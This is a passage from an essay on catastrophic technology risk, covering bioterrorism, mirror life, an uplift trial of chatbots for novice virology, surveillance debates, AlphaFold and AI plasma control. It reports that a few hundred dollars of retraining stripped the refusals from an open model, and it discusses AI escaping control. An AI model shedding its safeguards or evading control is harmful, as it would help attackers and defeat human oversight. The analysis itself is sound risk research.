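Aum had money, scientists and several years, but it killed only about one person for every hundred thousand that its sarin could in theory have killed. Much of that gap comes from the difficulty of getting a poison to its victims. A contagious germ would reduce this difficulty, because the victims would spread it themselves. Aum is therefore good evidence that making weapons is hard for small groups, but weaker evidence about how much harm a group could do if it overcame that difficulty. Nielsen worries that advanced AI may "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

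Some of what it takes to engineer a pathogen has become cheaper. Around 2000, companies charged several dollars for each letter of a made-to-order gene, and twenty years later less than ten cents. AI systems can now also design new proteins and other molecules.

The American nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor once said he knew a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. Nielsen reports that at least two people then drew up plausible designs for home-made nuclear bombs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is so hard to get. Biology has no obvious equivalent of fissile material, since organisms copy themselves. Bostrom therefore suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies should supply synthetic DNA, and that people should not be free to buy their own machines for making it.

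Another uncertainty is whether a pathogen capable of ending civilisation is possible. Nielsen says that viruses already exist with each of the feared properties, such as very fast spread or very high lethality, and that scientists are slowly learning to combine these properties. In one well-known accident, researchers engineered a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. But Nielsen accepts that nobody knows whether a single human virus could have all these properties.

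### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be a copy of an ordinary bacterium with every such molecule reversed.

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. As Nielsen summarises the concern, immune defences might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, which could then spread unchecked and drive many species to extinction. Mirror bacteria are still hypothetical. Some of the scientists who signed the warning had been working towards mirror life and publicly gave up that work.

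This is close to what Ćirković recommends. Researchers saw what looked like a black ball and decided to leave it in the urn. Conditions were favourable, however. The technology was still years away, and the few laboratories working towards it were driven more by curiosity than by profit. Persuading people to give up a technology that already makes money or wins wars would be much harder.

Like the fear of igniting the atmosphere, the warning rests on a mechanism that other scientists can examine. Testing all of it would mean creating the danger, but researchers can safely test parts of it, for example by checking how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules.

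### A trial with novices

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, do well on written tests of biological knowledge, in some cases better than experts. Those results don't show whether the models help a beginner in a laboratory, where the work also depends on manual skill and on knowledge that people rarely write down. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question, the largest public one of its kind.

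The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These versions of the models lacked the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

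Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They knew what they had to achieve but not how, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks were the core steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The trial used a harmless virus of the kind that doctors use in gene therapy.

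Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be chance. So few people finished that the trial could not have detected even a large effect. If AI had doubled the success rate, about ten people would have finished with it and five without, which could also have been chance.

In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was slightly wider and met it. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and on 21 of them, the AI group had a higher completion rate.

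After seeing the results, they combined all the tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, though the model gave an 86% probability that it helped. The same model directly estimated the effect on the whole core sequence at 1.3 times, with a similarly wide range, so it would be a mistake to calculate that effect by multiplying 1.4 by itself three times.

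Judging from the chat records, the effect may have been small because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, though they gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think less of it, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

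Some of these limits may not last. Since the summer of 2025, developers have released much stronger models, which may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. A chatbot that watches through a camera could also correct a beginner's lab technique, though it could not do the physical work.

About one novice in fifteen completed the sequence in eight weeks without a teacher or AI. These novices had a stocked laboratory, a harmless virus and a legal reason to be there, and following a known method is much easier than inventing a new pathogen. Even so, any future help from AI would add to a success rate that is already above zero.

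AI developers judged models of the same generation more cautiously. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July.

These decisions are consistent with the trial. A company may be unable to rule out a danger without having shown that it exists, and finding no clear effect in 153 novices leaves open the possibility of one. Neither the decisions nor the trial shows how much AI would help a trained biologist or a well-funded team, who are more likely to succeed in the first place.

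### Attack and defence

A terrible pathogen would devastate civilisation only if the defences against it failed. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok argues that technological progress produces antidotes as well as dangers. Cheap and effective vaccines, better protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system could all protect people against a biological attack without requiring the police to watch every laboratory.

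His argument depends on every dangerous technology having an antidote. He derives this partly by assuming that a civilisation with all possible technologies would be safe, which is already most of his conclusion. Bostrom leaves open the possibility that some technologies have no antidote, which would leave the world permanently vulnerable.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives a more specific reason for hope. In its simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

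A toy example shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have a chance p of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the ones the defender missed. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is p × (1 − p). The attacker's chance of ending up with at least one usable flaw is as follows:

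| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance of a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

If AI made both sides much better at searching, software might therefore become more dangerous for a while and then much safer.

Biology may not work the same way. A software company can repair millions of computers overnight, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and manufacture and then has to reach people one at a time. Nobody can permanently repair the human body's weaknesses either. But some defences work against many pathogens. Clean indoor air, good masks and early detection of outbreaks would help even against a pathogen that nobody had foreseen, so defenders would not need to find every weakness.

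Nielsen uses fire to show that destruction can be far cheaper than defence. One person can start a fire at no cost and cause millions of dollars of damage. In 2014 the United States spent an estimated $273 billion on protection against fire and still lost $55 billion to it, or about five dollars in protection for every dollar of damage. Societies can tolerate that ratio, and they have had thousands of years to develop defences against fire, but they might have only a few months to develop them against a new pathogen.

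A general improvement in defence may also fail to help where it is most needed. If defenders gain the advantage in computing, in nuclear security and against nine kinds of pathogen, a group that wants to cause mass death can still use a tenth. The optimistic case therefore depends on defence keeping up in every field where an attack could be devastating.

### Power, whoever controls it

Artificial superintelligence means an AI system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Much of the debate about its dangers concerns whether it would escape human control. Nielsen thinks this emphasis is a mistake, because the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give whoever uses it, human or machine.

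He uses the phrase "recipe for ruin" for a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. The term is narrower than "black ball", which also covers technologies that are expensive and difficult to make. Nobody knows of such a recipe today. If one exists, superintelligence might quickly find what people alone would have taken centuries to find, or never found. Superintelligence could also give an unskilled person the equivalent of a team of brilliant scientists.

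Developers train today's models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen does not expect this to be enough. Armed forces and many supporters of open-source software will want systems without such limits. Removing the limits can also be cheap. He cites a study in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model and made it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic pathogen.

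Nielsen argues that alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend, speeds up AI development by making AI more useful and popular, which brings in money. His example is training with human ratings, which made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product and so helped start the present race. He believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

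One reply is that an aligned superintelligence could foresee dangerous discoveries and steer away from them. People have sometimes done this, as Szilard did with the chain reaction and the 38 scientists did with mirror life, and a more intelligent system should be better at it. It might also design the vaccines and detectors that a vulnerable world would need. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes made a related point to Nielsen, that if a single superintelligence came to dominate the world, its alignment would matter more than anything else.

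Nielsen accepts that alignment may be necessary but denies that it is enough. Szilard's foresight did not prevent the atomic bomb, because other people were free to build it. Unless one organisation becomes dominant, several will build superintelligence, and they will disagree about what their systems should refuse to do. This seems to me the strongest part of his case. An aligned system can decline to pursue a dangerous discovery, but to protect the world, it or its owners would also have to stop everyone else from pursuing that discovery.

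His claim that control is not the fundamental issue seems weaker. If superintelligent systems ran most farms, power stations and factories, they could kill people without any recipe for ruin, by cutting off food and electricity. The danger would then come from the loss of control itself, and alignment would be a direct defence against it.

The argument also depends on recipes for ruin existing, which Nielsen admits he cannot show. He describes a long exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects, who finds the vulnerable world hypothesis extremely unlikely. Neither could prove his case because the evidence was too indirect.

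### The price of protection

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives.
3. Build a police system that can stop almost any dangerous act before it happens.
4. Build global institutions that can make states cooperate.

He rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic, and says that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He thinks it makes more sense to hold back only the most dangerous lines of research, but this may just delay the danger.

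He also expects little from changing people's motives. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to destroy civilisation with a new weapon. It might take one or thousands. Halving their number saves civilisation only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, a halving covers about 0.3 of a step. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over three steps, the chance that the number needed falls in that gap is about 10%, and over six steps it is about 5%.

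That leaves policing and global government. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings in real time and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. A cruder measure would be to imprison anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. This could jail up to 99 innocent people for every real plotter, but Bostrom thinks the public would probably support it after a few great cities had been destroyed.

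For a pathogen that could kill billions, every country would need such a system, since a single country without one could shelter the attackers. Bostrom therefore thinks that policing would need strong global governance as well. The system might also have to exist in advance, because there may be only days or hours to act after a dangerous discovery appears online. One compromise would be to build the system and leave it mostly switched off, but he concedes that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a future ruler only has to switch it on.

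He offers the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, but does not say that the world should accept this bargain. He says that this reason has to be weighed against those on the other side, and that its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

Tabarrok argues that the proposed cure, a world government with total surveillance, would probably increase existential risk. States caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold of 15% of humanity killed. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's. A world government would need to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reasons to crush dissent and block any innovation that threatened its position. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself, two of the technologies people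 fear most.

He adds that governments do not always solve the problems they have the power to solve. Most states could tax pollution today, for example, but many subsidise fossil fuels instead. A world state would face the same lobbying on a larger scale, and no rival state would be left to show a better way.

Some of this evidence also supports Bostrom. The Mongol conquests were wars between peoples, which an effective world government is supposed to prevent. Bostrom also anticipates the objection about tyranny, arguing that a system designed carefully and begun in calm times might reduce that risk by keeping frightened governments from building a much worse system in a crisis. But Tabarrok's main point, which does not depend on the historical examples, is that a bad world government with total surveillance might last for ever, whereas a bad national government eventually meets rivals or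 collapses.

Whether global surveillance is worth its risks depends on how much it would reduce the chance of extinction and how likely it is to bring permanent tyranny, and nobody has good evidence for either figure. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a Type 1 technology will one day destroy humanity, and that surveillance would prevent four-fifths of such disasters. Surveillance would then lower the risk by eight percentage points. If permanent tyranny were as bad as extinction, surveillance would leave the world better off if it brought a 5% chance of tyranny, but worse off if it brought a 10% chance.

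Ćirković suggests that surveillance might also enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If oppression makes people want to cause mass destruction, an oppressive system creates some of the danger it exists to prevent. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it, and Aum Shinrikyo recruited its members in a democracy.

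Bostrom and Tabarrok disagree less about what to do now than their conclusions suggest. Bostrom recommends starting with limited measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and better tracking of key materials and disease outbreaks. Tabarrok accepts that moderately more policing of the riskiest technologies could do some good, but warns that the most dangerous states would be the least likely to obey the rules. They disagree more about what would work if somebody discovered a very easy way to kill millions. Bostrom thinks limited measures would fail and only near-total surveillance might work, while Tabarrok would rather rely on an open society to find the antidote in time.

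## Protein folding: what an optimiser solved and what else the same methods can do

People who think powerful optimisers help humanity also take their favourite example from biology. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of proteins so accurately that many scientists declared a fifty-year-old problem solved. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

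### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in about twenty kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines whether the protein digests food, carries oxygen or lets a virus into a cell. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so chemists want to know its shape.

Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply from DNA, but finding its shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). Over about fifty years, researchers worked out some 130,000 different structures, less than 0.1% of the proteins whose sequences they knew.

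A computer can't find a protein's folded shape by trying every possibility. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, roughly what you get from three choices at each link of the chain. At ten trillion shapes a second, trying them all would take 10³⁴ seconds, or more than 20,000 trillion times the age of the universe. Yet many proteins fold in less than a second, so they cannot fold by trying shapes at random.

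### How AlphaFold 2 works

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a system that works in five steps.

1. **Compare.** The program searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Positions that change together over the course of evolution are therefore probably close together in space.
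2. **Refine the pairs.** A neural network keeps a table with one entry for every pair of amino acids, describing how the two are placed relative to each other. It updates this table 48 times, drawing on the aligned sequences and on simple geometry. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.
3. **Build the shape.** A second network starts with all the amino acids at a single point, then moves and turns each one until together they form a structure. At first it ignores the links of the chain, so that it can adjust every part at once.
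4. **Repeat.** The system feeds its answer back in as a new starting point and goes through the process again.
5. **Score the result.** Each amino acid gets a confidence score, an estimate of how accurately the system has placed it.

AlphaFold 2 is a narrow optimiser, and most of its searching happened during training. DeepMind trained the network on known protein structures, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to them. This took about eleven days on 128 specialised chips. The trained system can predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids in about a minute.

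Since 1994 researchers have tested such programs every two years in a contest called CASP. Entrants predict structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the protein is in nearly the right place. The judges treat a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Hill and Stein report that winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 nearly 90 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

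In July 2021 DeepMind released the code, along with a free database of about 365,000 predicted structures that included almost every human protein. Until then, experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler et al., 2021). A year later the database held over 200 million structures. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) hosts it through its bioinformatics institute, EMBL-EBI, whose *AlphaFold Database release notes* list 241,070,489 structures in the latest full version. EMBL says more than three million people in over 190 countries have used the database.

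### What it leaves unsolved

Jumper and colleagues describe predicting a protein's final shape as one part of the protein folding problem. Another part is the path the chain takes as it folds, which AlphaFold 2 does not predict.

Proteins also move, and many change shape when they attach to a drug or another protein, but AlphaFold 2 typically gives only one default shape. Hill and Stein cite a comparison with about 100 experimental structures in which around 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were noticeably out of place. Such an error may not matter to someone who wants a rough idea of what a protein does, but it can mislead a chemist designing a molecule to fit a particular pocket.

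AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls sharply when it finds fewer than about thirty related sequences. It also does much worse on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with different proteins. Later versions can predict some of these combinations. In March 2026 EMBL and its partners added predicted structures for pairs of identical proteins to the AlphaFold database, 1.7 million of them according to Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database*. One slime mould protein had looked shapeless on its own, but the new prediction showed two copies wrapping around each other to form a stable structure. These additions don't cover pairs of different proteins, whose interactions drive much of what happens in a cell.

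### What it has done for research

Hill and Stein found no sign that free predictions had put experimenters out of work. Laboratories went on publishing new structures at about the same rate as before.

AlphaFold changed how researchers determine protein structures by experiment. In the most common method, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out its shape from the resulting pattern. This is much easier if they can start from the structure of a similar protein. By early 2024, when researchers used this shortcut on a protein with no close known relative, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

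Hill and Stein measured the effect on the rest of biology by comparing proteins that already had an experimental structure in 2021, for which a prediction added little, with proteins that had none. Research on the two groups had been growing at similar rates until then. Afterwards, the number of papers on proteins without a structure rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and the gap reached 35% to 40% by 2024. In one case, the biochemist Andrea Pauli and her colleagues used AlphaFold to identify a little-known protein that helps sperm recognise eggs in zebrafish, and then confirmed its role by experiment.

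These percentages measure a shift in attention. If biologists moved from familiar proteins to unfamiliar ones, the gap would widen without any increase in total research. The shift could still be valuable, since biologists had neglected many of the unfamiliar proteins for lack of a known structure.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists. The AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate, but published only 2.5% more papers. Clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold.

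The first of these figures seems hard to reconcile with the flat total that Hill and Stein found. One explanation is that the most productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold first and would have pulled ahead anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to correct for this by matching researchers with similar earlier records, but they still describe their results as associations. Google DeepMind (2025) calls the study independent, although the Innovation Growth Lab, which produced it, acknowledges the company's support.

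### The slow road to a medicine

Patients benefit only when a discovery becomes a treatment. Hill and Stein divide that process into four stages, and a predicted structure helps mainly with the first two.

| Stage | Main task | What a predicted structure offers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Show that a protein plays a part in a disease | Clues to what the protein does |
| Finding a molecule | Test which molecules attach to the protein | A shorter list to test, and ideas for improving the best ones |
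| Laboratory and animal studies | Check how the body handles the drug and whether it is poisonous | Little |
| Human trials | Show that the drug is safe and works | Little |

Even at the second stage, they found no increase in published tests on the newly predicted proteins in the first three years. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep much of this work secret. A likely explanation for this result is that companies have little reason to target many of these proteins, because nobody yet knows what they do.

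Developing a drug usually takes ten to fifteen years. Suppose one takes twelve, with five before human trials and seven during them. If AI eliminated the first five years, development would still take seven, making it only 1.7 times as fast. AI could help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

Manufacturing and delivery also take time. The American company Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. By the end of 2021, after nearly a year of vaccination in rich countries, fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose of any COVID vaccine.

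The first human trials of drugs that AI helped find have had mixed results. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target and to design a molecule, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. It tested the drug on 71 patients and published the results in June 2025. After twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But each group had fewer than twenty people, and the trial was mainly a test of safety.

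Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has got further. Its makers found it using both physics simulations and machine learning, and in December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda announced that the drug had succeeded in two late-stage trials. In May 2025 the American company Recursion dropped a drug that it had used AI to pick out for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

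None of these results is a good measure of AlphaFold, because most drugs now in late trials began development before its predictions came out. In April 2026, Hill and Stein thought it was still too early to expect drugs based on those predictions to have even reached human trials.

### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects much more from future systems. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that "powerful AI" would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. He wrote that the results might include the defeat of nearly all natural infectious diseases and most cancers, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years.

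Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most of the progress in biology, including gene editing and mRNA vaccines. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR gene editing, but took another 25 years to see how to use it. He concludes that a vast supply of brilliant researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He doesn't expect a hundredfold increase, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments must wait for the results of others.

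He replies that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect the benefit. Drugs that work very well get through trials faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two might have been enough. He is right that a small benefit takes more patients to detect, but a large benefit doesn't speed up the discovery of rare or delayed side effects, and a treatment for ageing might need years of follow-up however well it worked.

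It is too early to check this forecast. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs as millions of copies. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026. Even if it did, five to ten years of progress would end between 2031 and 2036.

So far the evidence comes from narrower tools. Amodei calls AlphaFold a "proof of principle", but its best-measured effect on wider biology is a shift of about 40% in the attention that one group of proteins receives, far short of a tenfold rise in major discoveries. He would reply that AlphaFold only makes predictions, while the AI he has in mind would also design and direct experiments. That is a fair distinction, but it makes AlphaFold's success weak evidence for his forecast. His company also sells the kind of AI the forecast is about, and he admits that AI companies can sound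 like propagandists when they talk about its benefits.

### From prediction to design

A protein designer starts with a job and looks for a sequence that will do it. An accurate predictor helps because researchers can check on a computer whether a proposed sequence is likely to fold as intended before making the protein. David Baker of the University of Washington received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, and Hassabis and Jumper shared the other half.

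Some of the benefits have already arrived. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID vaccine built around a particle that Baker's institute designed by computer. In January 2025 he and his colleagues reported that proteins they designed with AI protected mice from lethal doses of a cobra toxin. Many of today's best-selling drugs are also proteins partly designed by people. Nielsen (2026) says in *Which Future?* that he takes one for mild arthritis. AI did not design those drugs, but Nielsen expects it to design their successors.

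Whole genomes are harder to design, since many genes have to work together. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first working complete genomes written by AI. The genomes were for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of them killed strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural virus the designs were based on. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that no antibiotic can cure.

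This natural virus has only eleven genes, and biologists have studied it for decades, so the result is weak evidence of how soon AI could design a more complicated one. Nielsen finds experts sharply divided. Some think AI models of biology are greatly oversold, while others already look forward to artificial cells.

Evo 2's developers tried to limit the danger of one of the best-known models of this kind by leaving all viruses that infect people, animals or plants out of its training data. The model therefore performs very poorly when asked for a virus that infects humans. Nielsen doubts that restrictions like this will last, because gene therapy relies on viruses that can enter human cells, which gives companies developing it good commercial reasons to want a model trained on such viruses.

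Hill and Stein report that DeepMind and EMBL left viral proteins out of the AlphaFold database for safety reasons. This precaution also withheld structures that scientists, including vaccine researchers, could have used.

Chemistry has the same problem. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, reported that a model they used to look for medicines could instead propose thousands of toxic compounds within hours, including some known chemical weapons. They made none of these compounds, and producing a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists published improvements to the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, to help it recognise dangerous proteins that AI has redesigned.

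### From large benefits to the long run

AlphaFold's success shows that an optimiser can solve a problem that defeated people for decades, and that a great many scientists find the answer useful. If that eventually leads to cures, it could save millions of lives. For someone who counts only people already alive, that might justify a good deal of risk.

But most diseases have never threatened humanity with extinction, and Ord estimates that the existential risk from engineered pandemics is over 300 times that from natural ones. If he is right, curing cancer and every natural infection would make the world far happier but only slightly safer. The effect of these tools on existential risk depends almost entirely on how they change the risk from engineered pandemics.

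They could raise or lower that danger. Suppose better design tools doubled the number of serious attempts to cause a catastrophic pandemic, while better medicine cut each attempt's chance of success by 60%. Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics would then fall from one in 30 to about one in 38. If medicine cut the chance of success by only 40%, the risk would rise to one in 25. Nobody knows the size of either effect, and neither the CASP scores nor the studies of scientific papers help to estimate it.

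Nobody is known to have caused a disaster with AlphaFold in the five years it has been freely available, but that doesn't settle the matter either. Even if it had added one in a thousand to the yearly chance of catastrophe, the chance of seeing no such catastrophe in five years would still have been about 99.5%. Benefits like AlphaFold's appear early and often, while there is usually no sign of a tail risk (a small chance of an enormous loss) until the loss occurs.

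Protein folding was also unusually well suited to an optimiser. In *Starting at Go*, the cell biologist Rothman (2023) writes that AlphaFold's success was "built on decades of experimental protein structure determination". AlphaFold had tens of thousands of solved examples to learn from and a blind contest to measure progress. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson likewise conclude that AI can make progress on a bottleneck when the problem is clearly defined and the data already exist. Preventing a war or a deliberate pandemic is much less suited to an optimiser, because there is no database of correct answers and adversaries change their plans in response.

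Defenders of progress reply, correctly, that the same tools speed up work on vaccines and antivirals. This is the best reason to think AI in biology could lower existential risk. Knowing a protein's shape has already saved lives in a pandemic. Hill and Stein note that laboratories quickly worked out the structure of the spike protein, which the COVID virus uses to enter cells, and that this helped scientists design the mRNA vaccines.

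That success came from experiments, however, and before AlphaFold 2 was available. Moderna also needed only a few days for design, while testing and production took most of the year, so using AI to cut those days to minutes would have brought the vaccine hardly any sooner. Attackers have practical troubles of their own, as Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax attack showed, but only defenders are slowed down by having to prove to regulators that their products are safe.

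AI could make a bigger difference before an outbreak. Researchers could use it to develop vaccines and antivirals that work against whole families of viruses, then test and stockpile them in advance, when a seven-year trial would matter much less. But few customers will pay for protection against a disease that does not yet exist. Nielsen observes that markets supply safety well when the buyer feels the harm directly. Airlines lose passengers and money when planes crash, and deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years. In a pandemic, most of the harm falls on people who had no dealings with whoever caused it. Governments would therefore probably have to pay for most of this protection, years before anyone could be sure of needing it.

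## Plasma containment: what learned control adds to fusion, and at what risk

The methods behind AlphaFold can help people design poisons and pathogens as well as medicines. Confining a fusion reactor's plasma fuel looks like a safer use of optimisation, since a well-shaped plasma is of no use to a terrorist. This makes it one of the strongest examples for anyone who thinks that some powerful optimisation is almost purely beneficial.

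### Why the fuel is hard to hold

Most planned fusion power plants would join deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen, to make helium and a fast neutron. The fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. If the plasma touches the wall of its chamber, it loses heat and may damage the wall, as The Decoder's *Deepmind AI to improve nuclear fusion* explains. Because the plasma's particles are electrically charged, magnetic fields can hold them away from the wall. A tokamak does this with a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by magnetic coils.

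A plasma with a tall, narrow cross-section holds heat better than a round one, but it tends to slide up or down. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) estimates that this instability grew at more than 1,400 per second in one such plasma. At that rate, a small displacement would become a thousand times larger in about five milliseconds if left uncorrected.

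The plasma can also lose its confinement completely and release large amounts of energy into the machine, an event physicists call a disruption. Even a few disruptions could permanently damage the inner surfaces of ITER, the giant tokamak that 35 nations are building in France, according to *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024).

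### Learning to shape a plasma

Engineers usually calculate the coil currents in advance, then add separate controllers for the plasma's vertical position, horizontal position and current, and often another for its shape. Each new plasma shape takes a lot of work. Degrave and colleagues, at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, replaced these controllers with a single neural network. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher score.

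The score measured how close a simulated plasma came to its target shape, position and current, with a large penalty for breaking a safety limit. Training used two networks, an "actor" that set the voltages of 19 coils and a "critic" that learned to predict the future score from each choice. Those predictions guided which choices the actor learned to make more often. The actor had to respond within 50 millionths of a second on the real machine, but the critic could be larger and slower because the team used it only in training. Five thousand copies of the simulator ran in parallel, usually for one to three days.

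No simulator is exact, so the team varied quantities such as the plasma's electrical resistance between simulated runs. The actor had to learn to work across the whole range. The team also penalised it for entering conditions they knew the simulator represented badly.

They then ran the actor, with no further training, on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne with a chamber 1.5 metres high. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed over to the actor after less than a tenth of a second. In the basic test, which lasted about a second, the actor raised the current, stretched the plasma, moved it ten centimetres and shut it down safely. Its typical error in shape was 0.75 centimetres, well within the goal of two. In later tests it produced several harder shapes, and once held two separate plasmas in the chamber for a fifth of a second.

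Degrave and colleagues concede that existing methods could probably also have held the two plasmas, after a great deal of engineering. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that learning saves design work, but weaker evidence that it controls a plasma better than engineers can. Tracey and colleagues (2023) still listed limited accuracy, persistent small errors and slow training among the method's drawbacks in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, and tested improvements on TCV.

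In one experiment, the goal specified only the plasma's position and current. The network made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. This was a clever solution, but it shows that an optimiser may change anything its goal leaves out. A physicist who wanted a tall plasma would have had to include that in the goal.

### Steering clear of disruptions

Even when a plasma is held in the right place, it can break down. The most common cause of disruptions is a tearing instability, in which magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect. Efficient fusion requires high pressure, which often makes tearing more likely. In the conditions planned for ITER, a tear often leads to a disruption before operators can suppress it. Seo and colleagues therefore tried to stop tears from starting.

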